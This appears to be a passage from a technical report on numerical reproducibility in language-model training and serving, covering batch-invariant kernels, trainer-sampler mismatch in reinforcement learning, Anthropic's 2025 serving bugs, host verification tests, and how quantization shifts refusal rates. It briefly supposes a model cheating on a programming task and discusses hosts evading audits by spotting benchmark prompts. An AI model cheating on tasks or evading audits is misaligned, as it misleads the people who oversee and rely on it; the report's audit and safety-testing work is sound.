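One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can compute half each, and four can each compute one of the innermost pairs. The result stays the same because the grouping never changes, and all 12 combinations gave the same answer. Using this fixed grouping with the batch-invariant kernels made the model 22% to 63% slower on four GPUs, but it lets a trainer and a sampler with different layouts compute identical probabilities, which matters in reinforcement learning.

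Getting identical results on different chips is harder still. Calculating in 32-bit precision makes rounding differences so small that they rarely change a token, but Cooper and colleagues found that it still didn't produce identical numbers. For every matrix shape they tried, at least two of the three types of GPU disagreed. Their system, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition and avoids the tensor cores, using only instructions whose rounding follows a published standard. All seven test cases then matched bit for bit on all three types of GPU. ReproFuse covers the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation, but not attention or normalisation, so it doesn't guarantee that a whole model's results will match.

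NVIDIA offers a similar choice in its library of basic operations. Sums are reproducible on the same GPU by default. A stricter setting makes them match across different GPUs, but takes 20% to 30% longer on large inputs.

### Why determinism is cheap in training

These overheads seem hard to reconcile with ByteDance's experience. Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. ByteDance keeps it on in production.

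The main difference is that ByteDance needs only run-to-run determinism. A training job usually processes batches of the same shape on the same number of GPUs at every step, so engineers can choose a fast kernel for that shape and keep it. A serving engine that needs batch invariance must use the same order of addition for every batch size, and no single order is fastest for all of them. CoRun's results fit this explanation. With a fixed batch size, it could use ordinary kernels again, and its peak text-generation speed reached 83% of the normal engine's.

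ByteDance also had to control communication between machines. If a network card fails, NVIDIA's communication library may change how it combines gradients, which changes the order in which they are added. In one test, the same training configuration produced noticeably different losses under different network arrangements. ByteDance therefore fixes the all-reduce method and the number of channels.

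The 0.01% figure doesn't include the time ByteDance's engineers spent rewriting several kernels, including those that send tokens to experts. Other developers may lose more speed than ByteDance did. Thinking Machines notes that one widely used attention kernel avoids atomic adds in the backward pass by repeating some calculations, which takes 40% more arithmetic.

ByteDance's guarantee holds only while the layout stays the same. If a job continues without a failed replica, as Meta's jobs can, the gradients in that step add up differently. Engineers can repeat the step exactly only if the logs record which replicas took part.

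### Does safety work need exact results?

To investigate an incident, compare two evaluations or audit a training run, someone has to check a result against what the same calculation should have produced. Determinism makes this check useful for safety, because a mismatch then means that something in the hardware, software or input was different. If healthy systems often disagree with each other, people can learn little from a mismatch. Developers should therefore be able to run their systems deterministically when safety depends on the result.

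Engineers most clearly need a reference when they are checking whether the system worked correctly. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files. A log of its text and commands shows what it did, without a replay. But if engineers suspect a faulty server, they can run the same input on a healthy one. If the output matches exactly, the server was probably not the cause. A replay is much less useful for estimating how likely the agent is to delete files again, because one deterministic replay shows only one possible outcome. To estimate that, engineers need to run the situation many times with different seeds.

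An exact replay also needs exactly the same input, including the replies from any tools the agent used. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for one Llama model inserted the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the date in the prompt changed, and up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different answers on different GPUs, although the hardware did not cause the differences.

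A critic could object that safety evaluations are statistical anyway, so a statistical comparison is enough. Often it is. Suppose one version of a model refuses 95% of 2,000 dangerous requests and the next version refuses 92%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05/2,000 + 0.92 × 0.08/2,000) ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8 percentage points. The 3-point drop is almost four times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Rounding may flip a few answers in either direction, but that wouldn't change the conclusion. Determinism could even give false confidence here, because a score that comes out the same every time still depends on which 2,000 requests the developer chose.

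Statistical comparison fails when normal variation is larger than the effect. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the numbers in a training job by 1% or 10%. The loss initially moved by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. A defective chip can affect the loss less than changing the number of GPUs does. Engineers could average over many runs, but repeating a large training job that often would be too expensive. Comparing exact bits instead exposes the error at the first wrong number.

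If an auditor accepts small differences as rounding, a dishonest operator can try to keep its changes within that tolerance. An exact comparison removes that tolerance and doesn't necessarily require slow kernels. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* suggests that an operator could keep its ordinary kernels and record the batch sizes, software versions, GPU model and layout, so that an auditor with the same hardware could recreate the calculation exactly.

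## When the training and sampling programs disagree in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a rounding difference can change the model's weights, because the training program updates them using text from the sampling program. When a model is serving users, the same difference affects only one answer.

### Two programs, two sources of disagreement

The trainer and the sampler run the same model but do different work. The sampler generates answers token by token for many prompts at once, so developers use an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang. The trainer receives finished answers and can process all their tokens in parallel, but it must also compute gradients. The two programs therefore use different kernels. Zhang and colleagues note that samplers also tend to split each layer across several GPUs for speed, while many trainers do not.

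To learn from an answer, the trainer calculates the probability of each token in the answer. These probabilities can differ from the sampler's for two reasons. In numerical mismatch, both programs have the same weights but round or add numbers differently. In staleness, the sampler wrote the answer with older weights than the trainer now has. Many training runs have both problems at once.

The importance ratio measures the disagreement. If the trainer gives a token probability p and the sampler gave it probability q, the ratio is p/q. Suppose q is 0.2 and p is 0.1. The token then appears twice as often in the training data as the trainer's own probabilities would produce, and multiplying its contribution by the ratio, 0.5, corrects for this. Training is on-policy if every ratio is 1, which means that the model learns from exactly the probabilities that generated the text. (Researchers call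 a model's probabilities for its next token its policy.)

For a whole answer of T tokens, the ratio is the product

ρ = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (p_T/q_T),

so the logarithm of ρ is the sum of the gaps log p − log q. Suppose the gap is 0.001 at every token, about a tenth of a percent, and always has the same sign. Over 2,000 tokens the gaps add up to 2, and ρ is e², or about 7.4. If the signs were random, the gaps would mostly cancel. Their sum would typically be about 0.001 × √2,000 = 0.045, which gives a ratio of only 1.05. A small bias in one direction is therefore much more harmful than random noise of the same size.

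In practice, the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities varies widely from token to token. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a Meituan model, describes answers in which most tokens' probabilities differed by about 0.001, but a single token had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and 0.01 in the trainer. Training collapses often began with answers like these.

### Mismatch alone can make training collapse

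A collapse can have many causes, such as a badly designed reward or a learning rate that is too high. To isolate the effect of numerical mismatch, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a sampling engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems using either VeXact or vLLM and kept everything else the same.

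One experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, and made one update from each batch. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280. Its average training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached an average training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

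Another experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model without mixture-of-experts layers, using GRPO, a common training method, with several updates from each batch. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. Training was also more stable with VeXact than with vLLM in runs with other random seeds and with a Llama model.

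GRPO limits each update by comparing a token's new probability with its old one. In the run that collapsed, the trainer recalculated the old probabilities. Using the sampler's recorded probabilities instead prevented the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The researchers suspected that updates that looked right in the trainer did not have the intended effect in the sampler. In the first ten steps of a test on school mathematics, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction with vLLM (for example, a token from a good answer became less probable), and none did with VeXact.

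Engineers often watch for trouble by monitoring how far the trainer's probabilities have moved from the old ones. This measure also failed when the trainer had recalculated the old probabilities. It stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was falling, because it compared the trainer with itself. Comparing the trainer with the sampler gives a better warning. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that the gap between the two grew before every collapse they observed.

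### How a small bias feeds on itself

Tiny rounding differences can ruin reinforcement learning, even though supervised fine-tuning can remain stable on text from a completely different model. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) explain this difference with a term they call drift.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and earns a reward of 1 either way, so it has nothing to learn. The trainer gives each token a probability of 50%, but a rounding bias makes the sampler choose A 51% of the time. Each appearance of A pushes A's probability up, and each appearance of B pushes it down by the same amount. These pushes would cancel if both tokens appeared equally often, but A appears more often, so the net effect is a small push towards A, even though A is no better than B. The sampler then receives the new weights, its bias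 again makes it choose A slightly more often than the trainer's probability implies, and the next step raises A's probability further.

More generally, let R be the reward and s the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the token more probable. Averaged over the sampler's choices, the update is

E[R s] = E[R] E[s] + Cov(R, s).

The first term is the drift, which is zero when the trainer and sampler agree. The covariance reflects which tokens led to higher rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a fixed source, so the model changes less as it comes to match that source. In reinforcement learning, the source changes each time the sampler receives new weights.

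Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centering, subtracts the average E[s] from each s. It added less than 1% to training time, although the sampler must record the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at every position. They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base by storing the sampler's numbers less and less precisely. With 8-bit numbers, training was stable for 800 steps without correction. When the sampler also stored its key-value cache in four bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while training with score centering reached 52% accuracy.

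The stable 8-bit run is hard to reconcile with the VeXact experiment, in which an ordinary vLLM sampler ran into trouble after 280 steps. Marek and Ryabinin argue that mild mismatch needs more steps to do damage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the coarser sampler lasted longer. Answer length may also contribute, since the VeXact experiment allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens, while Marek and Ryabinin used short ones. The learning rate also matters. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that mismatch grows during training and that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it under control. Developers therefore can't assume a sampler that was safe in one run will be safe in another.

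### Correcting the weights afterwards

Multiplying each token's contribution by its exact importance ratio in theory removes the bias in that token's probability, but a few very large ratios can dominate the update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the ratios in a trained mixture-of-experts model. Its upper limit on the gradient error was more than twenty times as high with exact correction as with none.

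Truncated importance weighting replaces the ratio with min(p/q, C), where C is a fixed cap. If C is 2, a token with a ratio of 5 gets a weight of 2. This keeps the updates from growing too large but leaves some of the bias. It also corrects each token separately, without accounting for how likely the trainer was to produce the preceding text.

Qi and colleagues compared several methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should therefore reach nearly 100% accuracy on them. The ranges in the table cover two training frameworks.

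| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | bfloat16 | 73% to 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated token weights | bfloat16 | 82% to 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with whole-answer weights, dropping answers with ρ above 3 | bfloat16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Simple policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

Combining methods can work better. In the VeXact experiments, a run that truncated the token weights and also rejected answers whose total mismatch was too large closely followed the run without mismatch. But those experiments had an exact reference to compare with, which most developers lack when they choose thresholds. Rejecting answers also wastes the computation that produced them, and some of those answers may have been useful.

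A fixed cap also treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. If the trainer's odds for a token are twice the sampler's, the ratio is 1.9 when the trainer gives the token a probability p of 0.1, but only 1.01 when p is 0.99. A cap of 1.5 would affect only the uncertain token, although the programs disagree equally about both. Yu and colleagues use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), which falls as p rises. It gave the best average results of the methods they tested on five mathematics tests, for all three of their mixture-of-experts models.

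In GRPO, these corrections usually require the trainer to run an extra forward pass on each answer. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the extra pass makes up about a quarter of the trainer's computation. The corrections also leave what Qi and colleagues call a deployment gap, because they help optimise the model as the trainer runs it, but users get the model as the inference engine runs it.

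### Making the two programs agree

Qi and colleagues prefer to reduce the mismatch at its source by using FP16, an older 16-bit format with ten fraction bits instead of bfloat16's seven. FP16's rounding steps are eight times finer, and in their measurements the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller. Training was as fast as before, and FP16 made it more stable on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and a 14-billion-weight model.

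The drawback of FP16 is its narrow range, since it can't store numbers above about 65,000 and rounds very small gradients to zero. Training programs usually protect small gradients by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by it afterwards, but overflow could still be a problem in very large models. Sampling in 32-bit precision while training in bfloat16 also stopped the collapses, but it made sampling nearly three times slower.

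Mixture-of-experts models need extra measures because a tiny difference between the two programs can change which experts the model uses. If two experts have nearly equal scores, the sampler may send a token to one and the trainer to the other. Yu and colleagues found that these disagreements greatly increased the number of extreme ratios.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes a remedy called rollout routing replay. The sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still calculates each chosen expert's weight itself, so the gating network can keep learning.

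*Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training framework with this feature, which stores one 32-bit integer for each chosen expert in each layer. A model with 48 layers and eight experts per token therefore needs 1,536 bytes per token, or about 49 MB for an answer of 32,000 tokens. Replay can also distort learning. *PR2* (2026) points out that experts the updated gating network would choose may receive no gradient, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the resulting bias.

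The most thorough remedy is to make the trainer and sampler compute results that match bit for bit. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers did this for Qwen3 1.7B with vLLM and TorchTitan, a training program based on PyTorch. They checked every kernel in the forward pass, used vLLM's batch-invariant kernels in both programs, and wrote matching backward passes. The two programs' probabilities then agreed exactly. Over 100 steps, rewards were higher than when the sampler used different kernels.

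However, the exact version ran 2.4 times slower, so an ordinary run could have completed 240 steps in the same time. The demonstration also used a single machine and alternated between sampling and training, which few large runs do. The two programs still had separate copies of the model's code, so a small change to either could bring the mismatch back. Zhang and colleagues' fixed-tree kernels can keep the probabilities identical when the two programs split the model differently, and faster batch-invariant kernels such as DeepSeek's may reduce the slowdown.

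A reinforcement-learning run can be reproducible even if the training and sampling programs disagree, because they can disagree in exactly the same way each time. LMSYS reports two runs on Qwen3-8B with identical curves, using SGLang and a training framework called slime. This kind of reproducibility makes debugging much easier.

### Trading fresh data for speed

Using the same arithmetic in the sampler and trainer does not reduce staleness, which results from running them at the same time. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured the trade-off at ByteDance. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on six sets of mathematics problems.

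| Method | Time per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 97.0 seconds | 41.1% |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 26.2 seconds | 36.3% |
| Asynchronous with PACE | 28.2 seconds | 41.3% |

Unfiltered asynchronous training was 3.7 times as fast per step as synchronous training but scored nearly five percentage points lower. PACE, the researchers' own method, regained those points and kept most of the speed. The comparison is approximate, because they timed the steps on six GPUs but list sixteen for the 8B training runs. They report that PACE needed 47.1% less GPU time to match synchronous training, a smaller saving than one would expect from the step times.

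PACE separates the delay while the sampler writes an answer from the delay while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Suppose version 10 of the model writes the first third of an answer and version 11 writes the rest. If the trainer uses the answer at version 14, its tokens are 3⅓ versions old on average, and waiting accounts for three of those versions. When too many answers are waiting, PACE discards the stalest first. Discarding by age alone would penalise long answers, which often come from harder problems, so PACE gives less weight to the writing delay if the updated model still assigns the text similar probabilities.

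Other systems set a firm limit on staleness. Hu and colleagues allowed a lag of up to three versions when they trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. On 128 GPUs, throughput was 2.12 times that of synchronous training. In a separate test of 100 steps, rewards stayed close to those from synchronous training. A system that let several versions contribute to one answer earned lower rewards under the same limit. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports training up to 2.77 times as fast with equal or better final results.

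Longer delays are riskier. In *GAC* (2026), Qwen3-8B trained with existing correction methods at a lag of 16 steps scored four to five points lower than with synchronous training, and uncorrected GRPO collapsed at a lag of 32. The paper's own method almost closed the gap at 16 steps and remained stable at 32. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that the highest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps between weight transfers. A developer who transfers weights a quarter as often may therefore need to cut the learning rate to a quarter, which could cancel much of the gain in speed.

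A remedy for staleness may not help with numerical mismatch. In Marek and Ryabinin's tests on a small model, standard methods' limits on each update were enough when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, but the same methods collapsed with an 8-bit sampler. Score centering alone worked well with the 8-bit sampler, but with the stale one it worked best combined with importance weights. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) also found that score centering can perform worse as staleness increases.

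### Which model wrote the logged text?

Staleness complicates oversight because the text in a training log may come from an older model than the one in training. Suppose a developer finds that the model cheated on a programming task in an answer logged at step 5,000. If the system allows a lag of eight steps, the answer may have been generated with weights from step 4,992, and the checkpoint from step 5,000 may behave differently. The log therefore needs to record which version of the weights produced each answer, or each token if the weights can change partway through an answer.

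Some systems already keep this information for training. Li and colleagues record the version and probability of every token, while Hu and colleagues label each answer with the single version that generated it. The second approach simplifies an investigation because engineers need to load only one set of weights for each answer. In either case, the version label is useful only if the developer still has those weights. A developer who keeps only every hundredth version could not replay most answers exactly.

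Numerical mismatch creates a further problem, because developers observe the sampler's behaviour while the updates optimise the trainer's. The 17.3% of tokens that moved the wrong way are direct evidence that the two can differ. This suggests, but does not show, that an update meant to make a harmful behaviour rarer could have less effect in the sampler, or even the opposite effect. These experiments measured rewards and accuracy, mostly on mathematics problems, and did not test whether mismatch changes how often a model deceives users or refuses dangerous requests.

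The more immediate risk is probably that researchers will misdiagnose the problem. If a model's behaviour deteriorates during reinforcement learning, they may blame the reward when the cause is a disagreement between the training and sampling programs. They could check by repeating the affected steps with identical arithmetic in both programs. Even if an exact run is 2.4 times slower, repeating a few hundred steps would take far less work than redesigning the reward unnecessarily.

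## Whether every server runs the model that was tested

A developer usually tests a model on a few machines and then serves it from thousands. If the weights are public, other companies may serve it too, using their own chips and software. Customers see the same model name everywhere, but the safety test results apply to a server only if it behaves like the machines used in testing.

### When two deployments count as the same

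The simplest standard is that both deployments use the same weights. A company can check this by comparing hashes of the weight files, but the check doesn't cover any of the software between the weights and the user. Two of the bugs described below made a model's answers worse without changing its weights.

A stricter standard would require both deployments to give identical outputs. Most servers that work properly would fail it, because batch size affects rounding and services usually pick tokens partly at random.

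A third standard compares probabilities. Deployments A and B are the same if

P_A(y | x) = P_B(y | x)

for every prompt x and every answer y. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a definition of this kind, "behaviorally identical". But a host that merely lowers the default temperature would fail it while serving the right model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore draw up a list of legitimate settings, and call a host honest if the claimed model could have produced its answers under at least one of them. Someone has to decide what goes on the list. Storing the weights in four bits may be a normal commercial practice, for example, and still change how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

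Comparing one behaviour and setting a tolerance may be more useful for safety. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, treats two versions as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their rates of harmful answers lies between −5 and +5 percentage points. This margin is reasonable for common behaviours but too loose for rare ones. If the original model helps with 1% of requests for weapons advice, a version that helps with 5% could still pass.

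### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the bugs in unusual detail. The company runs Claude on Google's TPUs, NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and sells it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

| Bug | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Models | Share of requests |
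|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted tokens | 25–28 August (Opus); 25 August–2 September (Sonnet) | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Fault in approximate top-k | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus) | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

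The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would handle texts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company balanced load between servers made these errors much more common, and the rate peaked two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The bug was far rarer on the cloud services, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

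The second bug came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The answer to a question in English might have Thai characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. In its first public notice, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic said the problem with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours and attributed it to an update of the inference software.

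The third bug had a longer history. Before choosing a token, the server discards the least probable candidates, keeping just enough to cover, say, 99% of the total probability. Claude's weights are spread over many chips, so the chips must sort the candidates together. The model calculated the probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the TPU, switched some operations to 32-bit precision to make them faster. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable.

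A rounding mismatch could remove the most probable token. For example, a probability of 0.3012 in 32-bit precision rounds to about 0.3008 in bfloat16. If one operation computes the maximum as 0.3012 and another keeps only tokens that reach it, the second operation compares 0.3008 with 0.3012 and discards the token.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the underlying precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. This method should make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

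The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was only slightly slower.

### Why it took so long to find them

Anthropic normally checks an update with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of users. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The scores were also too noisy. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, a fault in 0.8% of requests would have lowered the average score by less than one point. On a 500-question test with a score of 80%, the standard error alone is

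√(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 points. A test that reached only the correct servers would not have detected the misrouting at all.

Sticky routing made the damage uneven. After one request went to a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain 50 requests each, and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted. If the router chose a server afresh for each request, about a third of the conversations would contain a misrouted request, usually only one. If every conversation stayed on its first server, the bug would affect only about eight conversations but could spoil all 50 answers in each. The average rate of misrouting is 0.8% in both cases, so it can't show that a few users are getting a much worse model.

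Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the answers people were complaining about. The reports they received were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

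Engineers could have tested for that connection without reading any private text if each complaint had recorded which server handled the request. OpenAI built something similar a few weeks later for Codex, its programming agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a feedback command that lets engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran the model.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating feedback without giving up privacy.

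### Faults in the software around the model

A model's responses can also get worse when the inference servers are working correctly. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code's users complained again, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to the product's software. The API, which other programs use to access Claude, was unaffected.

The most instructive of the three causes involved the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally sends this reasoning back with each new message so that the model can see why it took its previous steps. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change that was supposed to save money by deleting the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving the model with only its latest block of reasoning. Users described the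 model as forgetful and repetitive.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers did not fix it until 10 April. Anthropic reports no harm to safety, but a bug like this could cause some. For example, an agent might conclude that it must not touch a certain file, lose that reasoning, and edit the file an hour later.

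Another cause was a single instruction to be brief, which Anthropic added to the system prompt (the text that a product puts before the user's messages). Several weeks of internal testing found no problem. When Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction four days after release. Anthropic had also deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, but reversed the change after complaints.

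OpenAI's investigation of Codex found several small faults rather than a single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the company stopped using it. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, the model switched languages in the middle of an answer because of a bug in the code that restricts which tokens it may choose. Tibo also reports that the team removed over 60 feature flags, which turn individual changes on or off. Sixty independent flags allow about 10¹⁸ configurations, so no team could have tested more than a tiny fraction of them.

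Some faults appear only under heavy load. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the Chinese company's account, describes garbled and repetitive answers from the company's GLM-5 models. The system released memory in the key-value cache and reused it while data for an earlier request could still be arriving. Engineers could not reproduce the errors on a lightly loaded machine.

### Different hosts of the same open model

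When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over how other companies run the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, received complaints that Kimi K2 used tools unreliably, and found large differences between the companies hosting it. The *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot AI's own service.

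It first checks whether the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, at the right times. Let a be the number of requests on which both services call a tool, b the number on which only the host does, and c the number on which only Moonshot does. The score is

F₁ = 2a / (2a + b + c).

A second measure is the share of the host's tool calls that have the correct format.

In a November 2025 test of one Kimi K2 version, Moonshot's service called tools 1,274 times and the host Nebius only 644 times. Nebius scored 50.6% for calling tools at the right times, which means the two services agreed on calling a tool for about 485 requests. Another host, Groq, scored only 69.5% on this measure, although all its calls had the correct format. A third host, Together, reached Moonshot's pass mark on this measure, but 28% of its calls had the wrong format.

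Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% when the company ran the test on it repeatedly, so it would have failed if the test had required identical behaviour. Moonshot therefore set the pass mark at 80%.

Some of the differences came from steps that the weights don't include. For instance, Moonshot's service renames the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them, which a host that only downloaded the model would not do. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, which control how the software arranges a conversation into one text for the model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores for a later version to hosts and users choosing the wrong sampling settings.

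Moonshot's newer test has six parts, including long mathematics problems that can expose cache bugs and damage from low-precision numbers. It takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. None of the six parts measures refusals, so a host could pass them all with a version of Kimi that is easier to misuse.

### Can a customer tell which model is answering?

A dishonest host could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that the host could also recognise benchmark questions and use the real model for those. An auditor therefore needs prompts that look like ordinary traffic, and a test that works even when most of the answers come from the real model.

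API-TAIL, the test by Mei and colleagues, does this for models with public weights. The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and runs the claimed model on the same text to see how surprising each answer is. For token t, let sₜ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. Let Hₜ be the average value of sₜ that the model's own choices would produce, and σₜ² its variance. The score for the whole answer is

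z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Answers from the claimed model should mostly score near zero. Changing the temperature or a similar setting tends to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the single temperature that brings the total score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The alarm threshold comes from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one test with short answers, the alarm went off if more than 7 of the 200 answers scored above 3. If a host substitutes another model for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from that model, so the test can detect the substitution even if it misses more than half of them.

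The table shows how often API-TAIL detected a host that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of requests.

| Substitute | Short answers, 200 requests | Short answers, 400 requests | Long answers, 200 requests | Long answers, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
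| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller) | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that appeared to be honest, and a test cost less than 16 cents, not counting a few minutes of GPU time. Mei and colleagues also calibrated two older tests, including the rank-based one, for the same range of legitimate settings. Neither detected any of the substitutions it was tried on.

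The second row of the table shows a serious weakness. Even when a quarter of the long answers came from the previous release on the developer's platform, API-TAIL detected this at most 7% of the time. An older release may have different safety training, so an undetected swap could matter.

A host can also pass while serving a compressed copy, because the list of legitimate configurations includes versions with 4-bit and 8-bit weights. That makes sense for a test of whether customers get the model they paid for, but separate measurements are needed to tell whether the compressed copies are as safe as the original.

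### How compression changes refusals

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values (which the software then rescales), and the copy needs about a quarter of the original's memory. Hosts and hobbyists often check that the copy is still capable but just assume it is still safe.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine of them, answer quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 12 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. The worst was a Llama model with one billion weights, whose refusals fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. Another common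 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed refusals by more than 3 points when an AI model judged the answers.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya gave the same 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, to Llama-3.2-3B and a 4-bit copy. The original complied with 45.0% and the copy with 34.8%. The copy refused 54 prompts that the original had answered and answered 13 that the original had refused. If compression had no overall effect, the difference between those two numbers would typically be about √(54 + 13) ≈ 8. The actual difference was 41, or five standard errors. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harmful ones.

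A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, an AI judge rated the copy's continuations harmful 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Human labels suggested a larger increase of 19 percentage points, but with a margin of error of about 14 points.

To find out why, Kaya changed the original weights by the same amount in random patterns, which on average had almost no effect on refusals. Applying half of the real rounding error to Llama barely affected its ability to predict text but reduced its compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. The effect therefore depends on exactly how the weights in a particular copy are rounded, and it can't be predicted from the number of bits or a general quality test.

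Averages over several models can hide how much quantization changes each one. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused an average of 18.6% of safe requests in their original form and 19.1% in 4-bit form. But one model's rate rose by 22 percentage points and another's fell by 15.

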